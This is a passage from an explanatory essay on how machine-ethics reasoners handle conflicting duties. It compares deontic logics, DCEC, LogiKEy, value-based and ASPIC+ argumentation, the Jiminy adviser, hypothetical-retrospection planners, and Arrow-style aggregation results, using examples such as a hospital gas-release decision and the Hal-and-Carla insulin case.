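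Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, rank moral theories instead of single duties. Their planner considers sequences of actions with uncertain results, and they test it on whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. Stakeholders put the theories in a lexicographic order, where a lower theory matters only if the options tie under every theory above it. They can also express uncertainty between theories. A strict order gives a verdict unless the options tie under every theory, but the slightest difference under the first theory outweighs everything below it. For example, if a prohibition on killing comes first and saving lives second, the gas stays off whether the ward holds three patients or three hundred.

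### Letting both duties stand

A third approach accepts that the machine really has both duties and changes the logic so that nothing absurd follows. The last line of the derivation of O(M) needed both duties at once, so we can block it by not allowing separate obligations to be combined. We keep only the rule that if p implies q, then O(p) implies O(q), and replace axiom D with the weaker axiom that nothing impossible is obligatory. O(R) and O(not-R) are then both true, O(R and not-R) is false, and O(M), the conclusion about the ward's doors, no longer follows.

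This also blocks some reasoning we want. Suppose the machine ought to release the gas or start a water mist, and it ought not to release the gas. It seems to follow that it ought to start the mist, but this inference combines two obligations. To allow it, an engineer has to specify which obligations may be combined, perhaps those that don't conflict with any other.

Input/output logic treats norms as rules for turning facts into duties, rather than as statements that are true or false. Given the facts about the technician and the ward, the two monitors' rules produce "release" and "don't release". The simplest version then adds everything that follows logically from those duties, so every action becomes obligatory again. More careful versions use only sets of rules whose results are consistent, as Horty's theory does.

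This does not settle what the machine should do about the gas. The conflict is now visible and harmless to the rest of the machine's reasoning, which may be enough if the machine can refer the matter to a person. A machine that has to act before anyone answers also needs a ranking of the obligations.

### Two opposed duties in DCEC

DCEC's obligation operator, O(a, t, φ, χ), is conditional too, with φ as the condition and χ as what agent a ought to do. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord don't prove their claim that it blocks the usual contradictions, but for our example it is easy to see why it does. None of the inference schemata they print combines two obligations or makes opposed ones inconsistent. If σ describes the emergency, DCEC can contain both of these:

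O(machine, t, σ, release)
O(machine, t, σ, not release)

So far DCEC simply lets the conflict stand. But it also has a schema that turns obligations into intentions:

*From B(a, t, φ), B(a, t, O(a, t, φ, χ)) and O(a, t, φ, χ), infer I(a, t, χ).*

Under this schema, an agent intends to do its duty if it actually has the duty, believes that it has it, and believes that the duty's condition is met. The schema gave the machine in the trolley cases its intention to save the two people on the track. Govindarajulu and colleagues use a simpler version in a small fragment of DCEC. There, the agent's beliefs alone produce a goal, so an agent that mistakenly believes it has a duty still gets the goal.

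Both schemata leave some room for an adjudicator. When the room monitor says that the machine ought not to release the gas, the machine comes to believe only that the monitor believes this. It has no intention yet, so it can still reject the report. But if the machine has both duties and believes that it does, it intends both to release the gas and not to release it. These intentions don't formally contradict each other, because DCEC has no rule that an agent's intentions must be consistent, but they leave the machine without a plan.

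The schema from intention to perception, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also printed in 2017, makes matters worse. It lets a prover infer that an action happens whenever an agent intends it, but it doesn't cover refraining from an action. If a programmer uses it together with the schema for obligations, the prover can derive that the machine releases the gas even though the machine also intends not to, so the duty to act wins only because of how the schema is written.

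Suppose the gas example is replaced with two duties to act, such as giving a single health pack to each of two injured soldiers. The prover can derive that the robot gives the whole pack to each soldier. Since only one of them can have it, this is a contradiction, from which the prover can derive any statement.

The same pair of schemata makes Chisholm's story impossible. If Jones knows that he ought to help his neighbours, he intends to go, so he goes. The fourth sentence, that he doesn't go, then contradicts the first. An agent in this version of DCEC can't knowingly fail to do what it ought to do, so contrary-to-duty obligations about such failures never apply. The schemata cause this problem, not the conditional operator. The simplest remedy is to drop the schema from intention to perception and treat the other as defeasible, so that an agent forms an intention only if no conflicting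 duty stands in the way.

### One health pack and two soldiers

The soldiers come from the Rensselaer group's work on dilemmas, part of a project with Brown University and Tufts University funded by the US Office of Naval Research. RAIR Lab describes it as a response to an experiment by Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu. Their robot, which had a very simple ethical program, had to choose which of two humans to save, but it could not decide and let both die. The Rensselaer group put a simulated robot in a similar position in PAGI World, a two-dimensional environment for testing AI programs. The robot had to give health packs to injured soldiers, but there was only one pack for two soldiers.

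The robot, which reasons in a version of DCEC, recognizes the dilemma and first looks for a creative solution, such as dividing the pack in half. If a solution satisfies its obligations well enough, the robot takes it. Otherwise it forces itself to choose. This is sensible, since saving one soldier is better than saving neither. But the result depends largely on what counts as "well enough". If each soldier needs the whole pack to live, both will die if the robot divides it, which is the outcome it is supposed to avoid.

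The doctrine of double effect doesn't help the robot choose between the two soldiers, because it permits helping either one. In both cases, helping prevents a death, isn't forbidden, and doesn't use the other soldier's death as a means. In the server room, the doctrine is too restrictive. The machine has a duty not to release the gas, so the doctrine rules out releasing it regardless of the harms and benefits. If keeping the gas off is also forbidden, the doctrine permits neither option.

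Govindarajulu and colleagues define a moral dilemma as a situation where every available action has both significantly good and significantly bad consequences. This differs from a conflict of duties. Someone who has promised to have lunch with two friends in different cities at the same time has conflicting duties, though little harm will result. A utilitarian whose only duty is to minimize deaths has no conflicting duties but may still have only terrible options. They also require an ethical reasoner to be capable of "answer finding", which means finding the most ethical action available as well as proving that a given action is ethical. Finding that action requires comparing the options, whether or not there is a dilemma, and a proof about one option doesn't do this.

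A machine often can't tell at first whether it is in a dilemma. In *Quasi-Dilemmas for Artificial Moral Agents*, Kasenberg, Sarathy and colleagues (2018) describe situations where an agent is unsure whether more planning or exploration would reveal a way to satisfy all its moral requirements, and they argue that designers should build agents to handle these cases. The machine in the server room may not know whether the technician could get out in forty seconds if it sounded an alarm. Waiting to find out might let it satisfy both duties, or might use up forty seconds that the ward needed.

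Bringsjord and colleagues set dilemmas aside in their 2021 paper, but observe that a logic-based agent can't resolve them unless it can adjudicate between incompatible arguments. This ability may be necessary, but it isn't sufficient. Suppose one argument concludes that the robot ought to help the first soldier, and another that it ought to help the second. An adjudicator that grades arguments by likelihood may grade both conclusions as evident. That would establish that both duties are real, but it wouldn't give the robot a reason to fulfil one rather than the other.

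The group later came closer to a method for choosing among actions by combining graded beliefs with automated planning. It asked how an agent with inconsistent beliefs can maximize its chance of satisfying an obligation, and used the 2009 ditching of US Airways Flight 1549 in the Hudson River as a case study. This method suits a pilot who has one overriding duty, to get everyone down alive, and conflicting information about how to do it. When two duties conflict, an action that makes the agent more likely to satisfy one may make it less likely to satisfy the other, so the agent would also need to know how much each duty matters.

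### Testing a set of duties before anyone relies on it

Benzmüller and colleagues built LogiKEy, a framework for testing ethical and legal rules by computer, partly so that engineers can find conflicts during design rather than in use. They don't think anyone has yet found the most suitable deontic logic, so LogiKEy lets a user write down a set of rules, try them in one logic, and switch to another if the results are absurd.

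Writing a new prover for every deontic logic would take too long. LogiKEy instead translates each one into higher-order logic, which allows "all" and "some" to range over properties and functions as well as things, and for which powerful provers already exist. The translation treats a statement as a property of possible worlds. "The machine releases the gas" becomes the property of being a world where it does. For system E, the translation needs a symbol for "at least as good as", and the conditional obligation O(q/p) becomes:

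*For every world v, if p is true in v, and v is at least as good as every world where p is true, then q is true in v.*

This statement about worlds no longer contains an "ought", so an ordinary higher-order prover can work on it. All of system E takes about 30 lines in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs. Benzmüller and colleagues call this translation a shallow semantical embedding. They cite a proof that it is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in E if and only if its translation is valid in higher-order logic.

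Isabelle/HOL also includes a model finder called Nitpick. If Nitpick finds a situation where all the rules are true, the rules are consistent. If it finds one where the rules are true but a proposed conclusion is false, the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

Benzmüller and colleagues tried this on the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR. The law requires a company to process personal data lawfully, and to erase the data if it has processed them unlawfully. They added a duty from a separate agreement, to keep the data if the processing was lawful, and the fact that a company had processed a man's data unlawfully. This has the same structure as the story about Jones. They then put the same questions to two logics:

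| Question | Standard deontic logic | System E |
|---|---|---|
| Are the rules consistent? | Nitpick finds no model | Yes, Nitpick finds a model |
| Does a contradiction follow? | Yes, with a proof in a few milliseconds | The provers find none before timing out |
| Does it follow that somebody ought to kill Mary? | Yes | No, Nitpick finds a counterexample |

Mary has nothing to do with the data. The question about her tests whether the rules imply arbitrary obligations.

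System E passes all three tests, but a user could still get the wrong answer from it. Suppose the user asks whether the company ought to erase the man's data, without stating any condition. In the best situations overall, the company processes the data lawfully, and in the best of those it keeps them. The rules then imply that the company ought not to erase the data, even though it has processed them unlawfully. To get the right answer, the user has to ask what the company ought to do given unlawful processing. Benzmüller and colleagues' published tests don't include either question. A compliance program based on E would need to put the relevant facts into the condition automatically, or it would recommend what a company that had broken no rules should do.

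The framework can also handle an entire ethical theory. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that all such agents have a right to freedom and well-being. If I act for a purpose, he reasoned, I regard that purpose as good, and I need freedom and well-being to pursue any purpose at all. I must therefore conclude that I have a right to them, and then that everyone else who acts for purposes has the same right. David Fuenmayor and Benzmüller formalized these steps in Isabelle/HOL, whose provers helped them find and fix some minor problems. Because the derivation from explicit axioms has now been checked, critics can no longer object that the conclusion doesn't follow, but they can still reject an axiom, such as the one linking what is good for me to what I ought to pursue.

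Machine checking of this kind has also revealed serious errors. An earlier prover, LEO-II, found a previously unnoticed contradiction in the axioms of Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God.

### LogiKEy and the cognitive calculi

Benzmüller and colleagues cite the automation of the doctrine of double effect as related work. They agree with the Rensselaer group that realistic ethical rules need quantifiers, but the two groups disagree about what gives an operator its meaning.

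| | LogiKEy | Cognitive calculi |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "ought" | Conditions on possible worlds or other formal semantics | Inference schemata |
| Main software | Existing higher-order provers and model finders | ShadowProver, built on a first-order prover |
| Evidence that rules are consistent | A model | No contradiction found so far |
| Belief, intention and time | The user adds them by combining logics | Built in |

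The third row matters most for conflicting duties. ShadowProver can show that a set of duties is inconsistent, but not that it is consistent. A model would show consistency, but the Rensselaer group rejects models of the usual kind. That choice also leaves DCEC without the truth conditions that LogiKEy's preferred method of translation requires. One could instead use a deep embedding, which describes DCEC's formulas and schemata as data inside higher-order logic. However, Benzmüller and colleagues warn that deep embedding usually hinders automation, and it resembles encoding the whole proof system, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord found too slow.

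The calculi are better suited to questions about who believes what. An adjudicator has to distinguish the room monitor's belief about a duty from the duty itself, and DCEC has that distinction built in. LogiKEy can also combine logics, and Benzmüller has automated a puzzle about what three wise men know about one another. But a LogiKEy user has to choose or build a suitable combination, give it a semantics, and prove that the translation is faithful.

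LogiKEy's model finders gave no useful response when a student embedded a logic of agency and time, because that logic has only infinite models and the finders look for finite ones. In 2019 Benzmüller and colleagues left the use of LogiKEy in working cars, homes and robots to future research, so their results concern the rules themselves and not how machines behave when using them.

An engineer could enter the two monitors' rules in system E and ask whether the machine ought to release the gas when the room is occupied and the ward is threatened. Nitpick should find one model in which the machine ought to release it and another in which it ought not to. The engineer would then know, before any fire, that the rules are consistent but leave this case open, and could ask the hospital which outcome it ranks higher.

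## How do other systems settle moral disagreement by argument?

Many systems that settle moral disagreements by argument use a graph instead of a logic of belief and obligation. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed describing a dispute by listing its arguments and recording which ones attack which. The resulting graph, called an abstract argumentation framework, leaves out what the arguments are about, so the same program can handle conflicting sensors, a lawsuit or a clash of duties. Later systems put some of that content back, such as the values behind an argument or the rules it uses.

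### Which arguments can stand together?

Suppose four arguments bear on whether anyone is in the server room:

| Name | Argument | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | The thermal camera shows a warm, human-sized shape, so someone is inside | Counter, Cabinet |
| Counter | The door counter stands at zero, so nobody is inside | Camera |
| Cabinet | A hot equipment cabinet is fooling the camera, so its image proves nothing | Log |
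| Log | The power log shows that the cabinet has been off all day, so it is cold | None |

Dung's method finds sets of arguments that can withstand attack. A set is admissible if no member attacks another and, whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks that argument back.

{Camera, Log} is admissible. Counter and Cabinet attack Camera, but Camera attacks Counter and Log attacks Cabinet. The set is also a *preferred extension*, meaning no larger admissible set contains it. The only other preferred extension is {Counter, Log}. Its only attacker is Camera, which Counter attacks in return.

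The *grounded extension* is more cautious. To find it, the machine accepts every argument that has no attackers, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats the process with what remains. Here, the machine accepts Log and rejects Cabinet. Camera and Counter still attack each other, so the process stops and the grounded extension is {Log}. This result establishes that the cabinet is cold but leaves open whether the room is empty.

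A machine that uses preferred extensions also has to decide how many of them must contain an argument before it relies on that argument. If one is enough, the machine may accept that the room is empty and release the gas. If it requires all of them, it accepts neither Camera nor Counter. The stricter policy suits deciding whether to release the gas, while the looser one would suit deciding whether to sound an alarm because someone might be inside.

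The graph can't break the tie between the two sensors. It would treat them alike even if the door counter had failed every day for a month, unless somebody added an argument about the failures.

### Taking a neighbour's insulin

In a moral debate, one argument can attack another without defeating it. Someone who wants higher taxes for the sake of equality may agree that enterprise deserves a reward and still rank equality higher. Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* therefore labels each argument with the value it promotes. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value.

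His main example comes from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. He enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out and uses some of her insulin. The questions are whether Hal was justified and whether he owes Carla compensation.

| Name | Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | A person may use someone else's property to save their own life | Life | No excuse, Others' lives |
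| Compensation | Anyone who infringes property rights must make up for it | Property | Necessity, Danger |
| Poverty | Nobody should die because they are too poor to pay | Life | Compensation |
| No excuse | Even starvation does not excuse theft | Property | Poverty |
| Danger | Hal is endangering Carla's life | Life | Necessity |
| Others' lives | Nobody may save their own life by endangering someone else's | Life | Poverty |

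We leave out Danger and Others' lives for now. If life ranks above property, Compensation's attack on Necessity fails. Necessity then defeats No excuse, and Poverty defeats Compensation, so Hal may take the insulin without paying. If property ranks above life, Poverty's attack on Compensation fails instead. Compensation then defeats Necessity, and No excuse defeats Poverty, so Hal is in the wrong if he can't pay.

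With all six arguments, the two value orders largely agree. Suppose life ranks first:

1. Only Compensation attacks Danger, and this attack fails because property ranks lower. The machine accepts Danger.
2. Danger defeats Necessity, since both promote life.
3. Necessity was the only attacker of No excuse and Others' lives, so the machine accepts both.
4. Others' lives defeats Poverty.
5. Poverty was the only attacker of Compensation, so the machine accepts Compensation.

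If property ranks first, the machine accepts Compensation at once, because Poverty's attack fails. Compensation defeats Necessity and Danger, and the machine again accepts No excuse and Others' lives. It therefore accepts Compensation, No excuse and Others' lives under both orders, and Bench-Capon calls such arguments objectively acceptable. He concludes that Hal may take the insulin only if he replaces it before Carla needs it.

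This agreement depends on Danger. If Carla is a pharmacist who doesn't need insulin herself, Danger no longer applies and the outcome again depends on the value order. One could object that another diabetic may rely on her supply, answer that she is well stocked, and reply that Hal can't know this. With these three arguments added, Hal must again replace the insulin under both orders. Two people who rank life and property differently can therefore agree about Hal if they agree on which arguments are relevant.

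A value order also makes the calculation easier. In an ordinary framework, deciding whether an argument belongs to at least one preferred extension is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to stay fast as the graph grows. If the value order is fixed and there is no ring of attacks among arguments for the same value, there is exactly one preferred extension, and a simple procedure like the one for the grounded extension finds it.

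The server room case contains such a ring. Releasing the gas protects the patients' lives and withholding it protects the technician's life, so both arguments promote life and each defeats the other. Bench-Capon calls this a dilemma in which we must choose "on no rational grounds".

One solution is to treat the same value as separate for different people. In *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon count Hal's life and Carla's life as separate values, and likewise their freedom, which each loses by running out of money. Each argument follows a template: in these circumstances, do this action, which will bring about this new situation, which achieves this goal and promotes this value. An opponent can challenge any part of it with one of 16 critical questions, such as whether the circumstances are as described. This produces 13 arguments about Hal and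 Carla, some of which depend on whether Carla can afford more insulin. Carla knows whether she can, but Hal doesn't.

Chorley, Bench-Capon and McBurney turned this approach into a Java program in *Automating Argumentation for Deliberation in Cases of Conflict of Interest*. The program tracks each person's health, money and insulin, and whether the shops are open, which gives 256 possible states. They consider five ways to rank the values, including "selfish", "noble" and "morally correct". A selfish Hal puts his own life first, then his wealth, then Carla's life, then her wealth. When both are selfish and have money, the program produces no objection to Hal's taking the insulin.

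Before choosing an action, the program checks whether the action might lead to a state the agent wants to avoid, whether the other person might fail to cooperate, and whether the action leads only to worse states later. It can answer an objection by working out what the other person would do. If Carla values her life above her money, for example, Hal can expect her to buy more insulin. But Hal must know how Carla ranks her values, and an adjudicator often won't know this about the agents that report to it.

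### Looking inside an argument

ASPIC+ builds each argument from premises and rules, some deductive and some defeasible, before drawing the graph. Because each argument's parts are explicit, ASPIC+ can identify which part an attack targets. It then uses preferences to decide which attacks succeed, and applies Dung's method to the resulting graph.

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) illustrates Pollock's two kinds of attack and a third kind with the example of a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where it is illegal. The home could do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the parents and the police.

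- The law's argument is that a minor who smokes marijuana is acting illegally, so the home should alert the police. The parents argue that once they know, it should not. The two arguments *rebut* each other.
- The child argues that the rule about illegality doesn't cover medical use. This *undercuts* the law's argument by attacking the step from smoking to illegality.
- The home has observed that the smoking is recreational. This *undermines* the child's argument by attacking its premise.

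The manufacturer also opposes calling the police, because it wants to do good to its customers and protect their privacy. The graph has two preferred extensions, one for calling the police and one against. To choose between them, Liao and colleagues rank the values behind each. Legality comes first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to customers and health.

They compare the two sets of values by the "democratic principle". Under this principle, one set is at least as good as another if, for each value in the other set, it contains one that ranks at least as high. Legality outranks every value in the other set, so the home calls the police. The name is misleading, since one top-ranked value would beat any number of lower ones. Under their alternative, the "elitist principle", the two sets tie because each includes the lowest-ranked value, health.

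### How the Jiminy adviser resolves a dilemma

The researchers, joined by Pere Pardo, dropped this fixed ranking of values in *The Jiminy Advisor* because they doubted that stakeholders would agree on one. The newer adviser represents each stakeholder by a set of norms, which it uses as rules for building arguments in the style of ASPIC+. Some norms impose duties, some grant permissions, and others specify what counts as what, as when a signature on a document counts as a contract. Permissions take priority over duties because they express exceptions.

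The main example is a smart speaker that overhears evidence of a grave danger to society. Its manufacturer has registered in Norway. Three stakeholders supply these norms:

- **The law.** The device must comply with the law. A company that does business in Norway must comply with the GDPR.
- **The user.** A device that collects data should protect its users' privacy. A device that learns of a grave danger should report it to the authorities.
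- **The manufacturer.** A device that detects such a danger should collect data without the users' permission. Registration in Norway counts as doing business there.

The designers also list which duties conflict. A conflict can run in one direction only. For example, protecting privacy attacks reporting the danger, but reporting doesn't attack privacy. The adviser then works through four stages, and can stop as soon as no dilemma remains:

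| Stage | What the adviser does | Duties it could accept |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stakeholders | Evaluates each stakeholder's arguments alone and compares the results | Comply with the law (law); protect privacy (user); collect data (manufacturer) |
| Pooled arguments | Puts all the arguments into one graph | Collect data and report; or protect privacy |
| Pooled norms | Also builds arguments from different stakeholders' norms | Comply with the law, report and follow the GDPR; or collect data and report; or protect privacy and follow the GDPR |
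| Ranked stakeholders | Applies its own rules about whose norms take priority | Comply with the law, report and follow the GDPR |

Pooling the norms makes this dilemma worse by adding a third position. The manufacturer's norm about registration and the law's norm about business in Norway together yield a new argument that the speaker must follow the GDPR. In another version of the example, the law permits companies in Norway not to protect privacy. That permission defeats the conflicting duties, so pooling the norms is enough to resolve the dilemma. The speaker then complies with the law and reports the danger.

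In the main version, the adviser has to rank the stakeholders. It puts the law above the manufacturer if the device collects data. It puts the law above the user if there is a grave danger, and the user above the law if there isn't. When the danger is grave, the duty to comply with the law defeats both privacy and secret data collection. Privacy was the only argument attacking the duty to report, so the speaker reports the danger.

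One can trace each step of this result, but it is odd to tell the speaker to follow a data protection law while rejecting its duty to protect privacy. This happens because the list of conflicts treats privacy as incompatible with complying with the law in general but compatible with the GDPR. The same list gives a stranger result if the speaker detects nothing dangerous, a case the article doesn't work out. The user then ranks above the law, so protecting privacy defeats complying with the law. The adviser therefore recommends that the speaker protect privacy, follow the GDPR and abandon its general duty to obey the law.

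The researchers assume that somebody will supply the ranking rules, but they don't let a stakeholder give itself priority by relying on its own disputed view of the situation. If a dilemma remains unresolved after all four stages, the adviser may either let the machine choose or give it as many compatible duties as possible. Letting the machine choose would be a poor answer for the one that controls the gas, which needs advice because it can't choose.

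Each stage adds arguments or attacks, and the number of possible extensions grows exponentially. The researchers suggest that a system making urgent decisions, such as a self-driving car, start with the separate stakeholders and improve its recommendation until time runs out. They expect later stages to generally give better recommendations, but in their example, a speaker that ran out of time after pooling the norms would face more dilemmas than one that stopped a stage earlier.

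### Choosing what one won't regret

Jiminy's norms apply to facts the machine already has, but many moral decisions depend on what will happen next. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023), Kolker, Dennis and colleagues build arguments from possible futures. They follow the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who proposed judging a decision by imagining how it would look after each possible outcome.

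Suppose you can either take an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. If you toss the coin and lose, you can still defend your choice because you had a good chance of something far better. If you take the apple, you have to admit that you passed up that chance, so you should toss the coin. Hansson asks whether the decision was flawed given what the agent knew. He avoids the word "regret" because people also regret things they couldn't have foreseen.

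The program makes one argument for each possible outcome, claiming that the action was acceptable even though it led there. An outcome of another action attacks this argument if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

1. Did this outcome violate a moral principle that the other outcome did not?
2. Was this action more likely to violate that principle than the other action?

For a utilitarian principle, the questions are whether the other outcome had more utility and whether the other action had more expected utility. For each action, the program adds up the probabilities of the outcomes that escape attack, then chooses the action with the highest total.

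Kolker and colleagues tested the method on a university library system. A student starts revising the night before a test, and the system notices that all the other students have borrowed the same book. If it recommends the book, there is a 60% chance that the student will use it. The student has a 70% chance of passing with the book and a 30% chance without it. But recommending the book uses the other students' data, and there is a 5% chance that they will find out.

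| What counts morally | Expected utility of recommending | Expected utility of staying silent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing is worth 1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing is worth 1, others finding out −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing is worth 1, others finding out −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Stay silent |
| Others finding out is immeasurably worse than failing | Not comparable | Not comparable | Stay silent |
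| Passing is worth 1, and misusing data is forbidden | 0.54 | 0.30 | Stay silent |

The expected utilities follow from the probabilities in the example. In the first three tests, the method chooses the action with the higher expected utility, as it always will when its only principle is to maximize one kind of utility. No outcome can successfully attack the action with the highest expected utility, because the answer to the second question will be no. Every other action has at least one outcome open to attack. Kolker and colleagues criticize expected utility for reducing everything to one number, but their method departs from it only when they add a ban or a kind of harm that no amount of ordinary benefit can outweigh.

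In the last test, every outcome of recommending the book breaks the ban, so all of them are attacked. Staying silent leads to a pass 30% of the time, and nothing attacks that outcome, so silence wins by 0.3 to 0. The program counts attacks without measuring how much is at stake, so the library would stay silent even if the test were a thousand times as important or the book would help a doctor save a patient.

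Kolker and colleagues' 2025 planner applies the same method to whole plans, with Hal and Carla as the test case. Hal's next delivery is 200 minutes away. Without insulin, he has a 60% chance of dying in each ten-minute step, and Carla has a 10% chance if he takes her insulin. Hal can search her house, leave money and go home, though the police may catch him. The planner scores each plan by multiplying the probability of each outcome by the number of attacks on it and adding up the results, then chooses the plan with the lowest score.

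When Hal's and Carla's lives rank equally, the planner has Hal take the insulin, with a score of 0.109. If Carla's life ranks higher, he has to stay at home because the planner permits no risk to her. Adding an equally ranked ban on stealing raises the score of taking the insulin to 0.237, but Hal still takes it. Replacing the ban with a milder rule that allows stealing with compensation gives a score of 0.147, and Hal leaves as much money as he can. Compensation may not explain the whole improvement, since the results table also lists Carla's life at a lower rank in that run.

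Unlike Bench-Capon's graph, the planner takes account of probability. In the graph, the argument that Hal is endangering Carla defeats the argument from necessity however small the danger, because both arguments promote life. The planner can factor in that Hal is in much greater danger than Carla, though this takes more computation. The example has only 286 combinations of state and time and runs in less than a tenth of a second, but Kolker and colleagues expect the time and memory to grow exponentially and recommend the method for small problems.

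Other systems let agents make moral judgments about one another's actions. Nicolas Cointe and colleagues did this in 2016 with answer-set programming, a form of logic programming. Kolker and colleagues suggest that such a system could supply the judgments about actions that their own arguments need. It could also help an adjudicator decide whom to trust. A guard who says the server room is empty to avoid a search has behaved badly, which is a reason to doubt the report. But to make this judgment, the adjudicator has to know something about the guard's motives as well as what the guard said.

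### What the Rensselaer group wants from a reasoner

Bringsjord and colleagues set out seven requirements for an automated reasoner in this field. Six of them are useful for comparing value-based frameworks, Jiminy and Pollock's OSCAR. OSCAR reasons forward from the information it has and backward from the questions it has to answer. It builds arguments in first-order logic and recalculates which ones are undefeated as it finds new defeaters.

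| Requirement | Value-based frameworks | Jiminy | OSCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraws conclusions when new information arrives | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resolves inconsistencies or tolerates them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Goes beyond true, false and unknown | No | No | Yes, with numerical strengths |
| Uses arguments with internal steps | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uses formal rules that a machine can check | No | Yes | Yes |
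| Reasons with operators for belief, intention and the like | No | No | No |

The remaining requirement is that the reasoner be able to deal with Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about combining people's preferences.

Bench-Capon's example supports the group's complaint that graphs discard the inner steps of arguments. He uses Compensation for two claims, that Hal should pay for infringing Carla's property and that he should replace her insulin so that she doesn't die. The second claim protects her life, so it could be a separate argument that attacks only Danger. If life ranks first, five arguments for life then attack one another in a ring. Necessity attacks Others' lives, which attacks Poverty, which attacks the duty to replace the insulin, which attacks Danger, which attacks Necessity. A ring with an odd number of equally ranked arguments has no acceptable members, and here nothing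 outside the ring survives either. Splitting one node into two therefore removes a verdict that seemed to hold under every value order, and nothing in the graph shows which version is right.

ASPIC+ and Jiminy keep those steps, so a machine can check that the speaker's duty to follow the GDPR comes from a fact about registration, one of the manufacturer's norms and a legal norm. Stricter checking would not have prevented Jiminy's odd advice about privacy, because every step follows from the norms and the list of conflicts, and the error is in the list. A badly chosen premise would cause the same problem in ShadowAdjudicator.

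Jiminy's stakeholders share one consistent set of basic facts, which is a more serious limitation for the adjudicator. They can disagree about whether a conversation counts as blasphemy, but not about whether anyone is in the room. Hypothetical retrospection likewise gives every argument the same information. Neither system can record the sensors' conflicting beliefs about the room, which the adjudicator starts from. Jiminy also has no quantifiers, so a rule about everyone in the building would need a separate version for each person.

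In return, Jiminy always finishes, at least in principle. Its statements are simple sentences and their negations, so a finite set of norms can produce only finitely many conclusions. If no norms lead back to themselves, it can also list every argument and extension. It may take a long time, but it can establish that there is no acceptable argument against an action. ShadowProver can't do this in general, so under the group's version of double effect, a timeout can look like the absence of a prohibition. A machine using a simpler logic could establish that no prohibition applies, provided the logic can express the relevant prohibitions.

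*The Jiminy Advisor* also disputes that a checkable proof explains enough. It argues that a regulator may be able to read one, but ordinary people need to know why the machine chose one option over another. The paper's adviser can explain its choices through dialogue. If asked why it didn't protect the user's privacy, it can reply that the duty to obey the law defeated the argument for privacy, and that the law ranks above the user when there is a grave danger. The paper reports no tests with users. Still, a householder who got this answer would at least know to challenge the ranking rather than look for an error about the facts.

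## Do impossibility theorems about collective decisions apply?

An adjudicator turns several agents' reports into one verdict. Economists and philosophers have proved that no rule for doing this can meet certain sets of modest-looking conditions, and the best known result is Arrow's impossibility theorem. People have told Bringsjord and colleagues that the theorem rules out their adjudicator. The researchers rightly reply that an adjudicator can escape it, but one of their two arguments misreads the theorem and the other doesn't fit the adjudicator they define.

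### Arrow's theorem

Suppose the machine in the server room can release the gas, start a water mist or wait. Three agents rank these options:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Gas | Mist | Wait |
| Agent 2 | Mist | Wait | Gas |
| Agent 3 | Wait | Gas | Mist |

Two of the three agents prefer gas to mist, two prefer mist to waiting, and two prefer waiting to gas. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so whatever the machine does, most of the agents would prefer another option. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox in the eighteenth century.

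In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule for combining rankings does better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule can handle any combination of rankings.
- **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- **Weak Pareto.** If every agent prefers one option to another, so does the group.
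- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** How the group ranks two options depends only on how the agents rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no agent whose strict preferences the group always shares.

Arrow proved that with more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions. A machine can still decide, but any rule it uses will break at least one condition, and an engineer can choose which.

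### Three clauses and three agents

The adjudicator's agents report claims instead of rankings, but majorities can be inconsistent about claims too, as the contract case with three judges showed. The result can be worse with three clauses. Suppose releasing the gas is permissible if and only if the room is empty, the fire will otherwise reach the ward, and the mist can't stop the fire.

| | Is the room empty? | Will the fire reach the ward? | Is the mist too weak? | Is release permissible? |
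|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agent 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each clause passes by two votes to one. An adjudicator that decides each clause by majority vote and then applies the principle will release the gas, even though all three agents think that doing so is impermissible. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives an example with the same pattern, in which workers decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution.

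The 2021 levels of belief, which depend on how many agents believe a statement, have the same problem. Each clause reaches level 3, and together the clauses imply that the release is permissible. "The release is impermissible" reaches level 4 because every agent believes it. The adjudicator could favor the belief with the higher level, but that stops working if a fourth agent accepts all three clauses. Three of the four agents then accept each clause and three reject the release, so all four beliefs have level 3.

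List and Pettit proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. They consider rules that take in each agent's judgments on some connected statements and produce a judgment for the group. They ask for three things:

- **Universal domain.** The rule accepts any combination of judgments, so long as each agent's own judgments are rational.
- **Anonymity.** It doesn't matter which agent holds which judgments.
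- **Systematicity.** The group's view of a statement depends only on the agents' views of that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

No such rule always produces group judgments that are complete (taking a side on every statement), consistent and deductively closed (including whatever follows from them). This is true even when the group judges only two statements and their conjunction.

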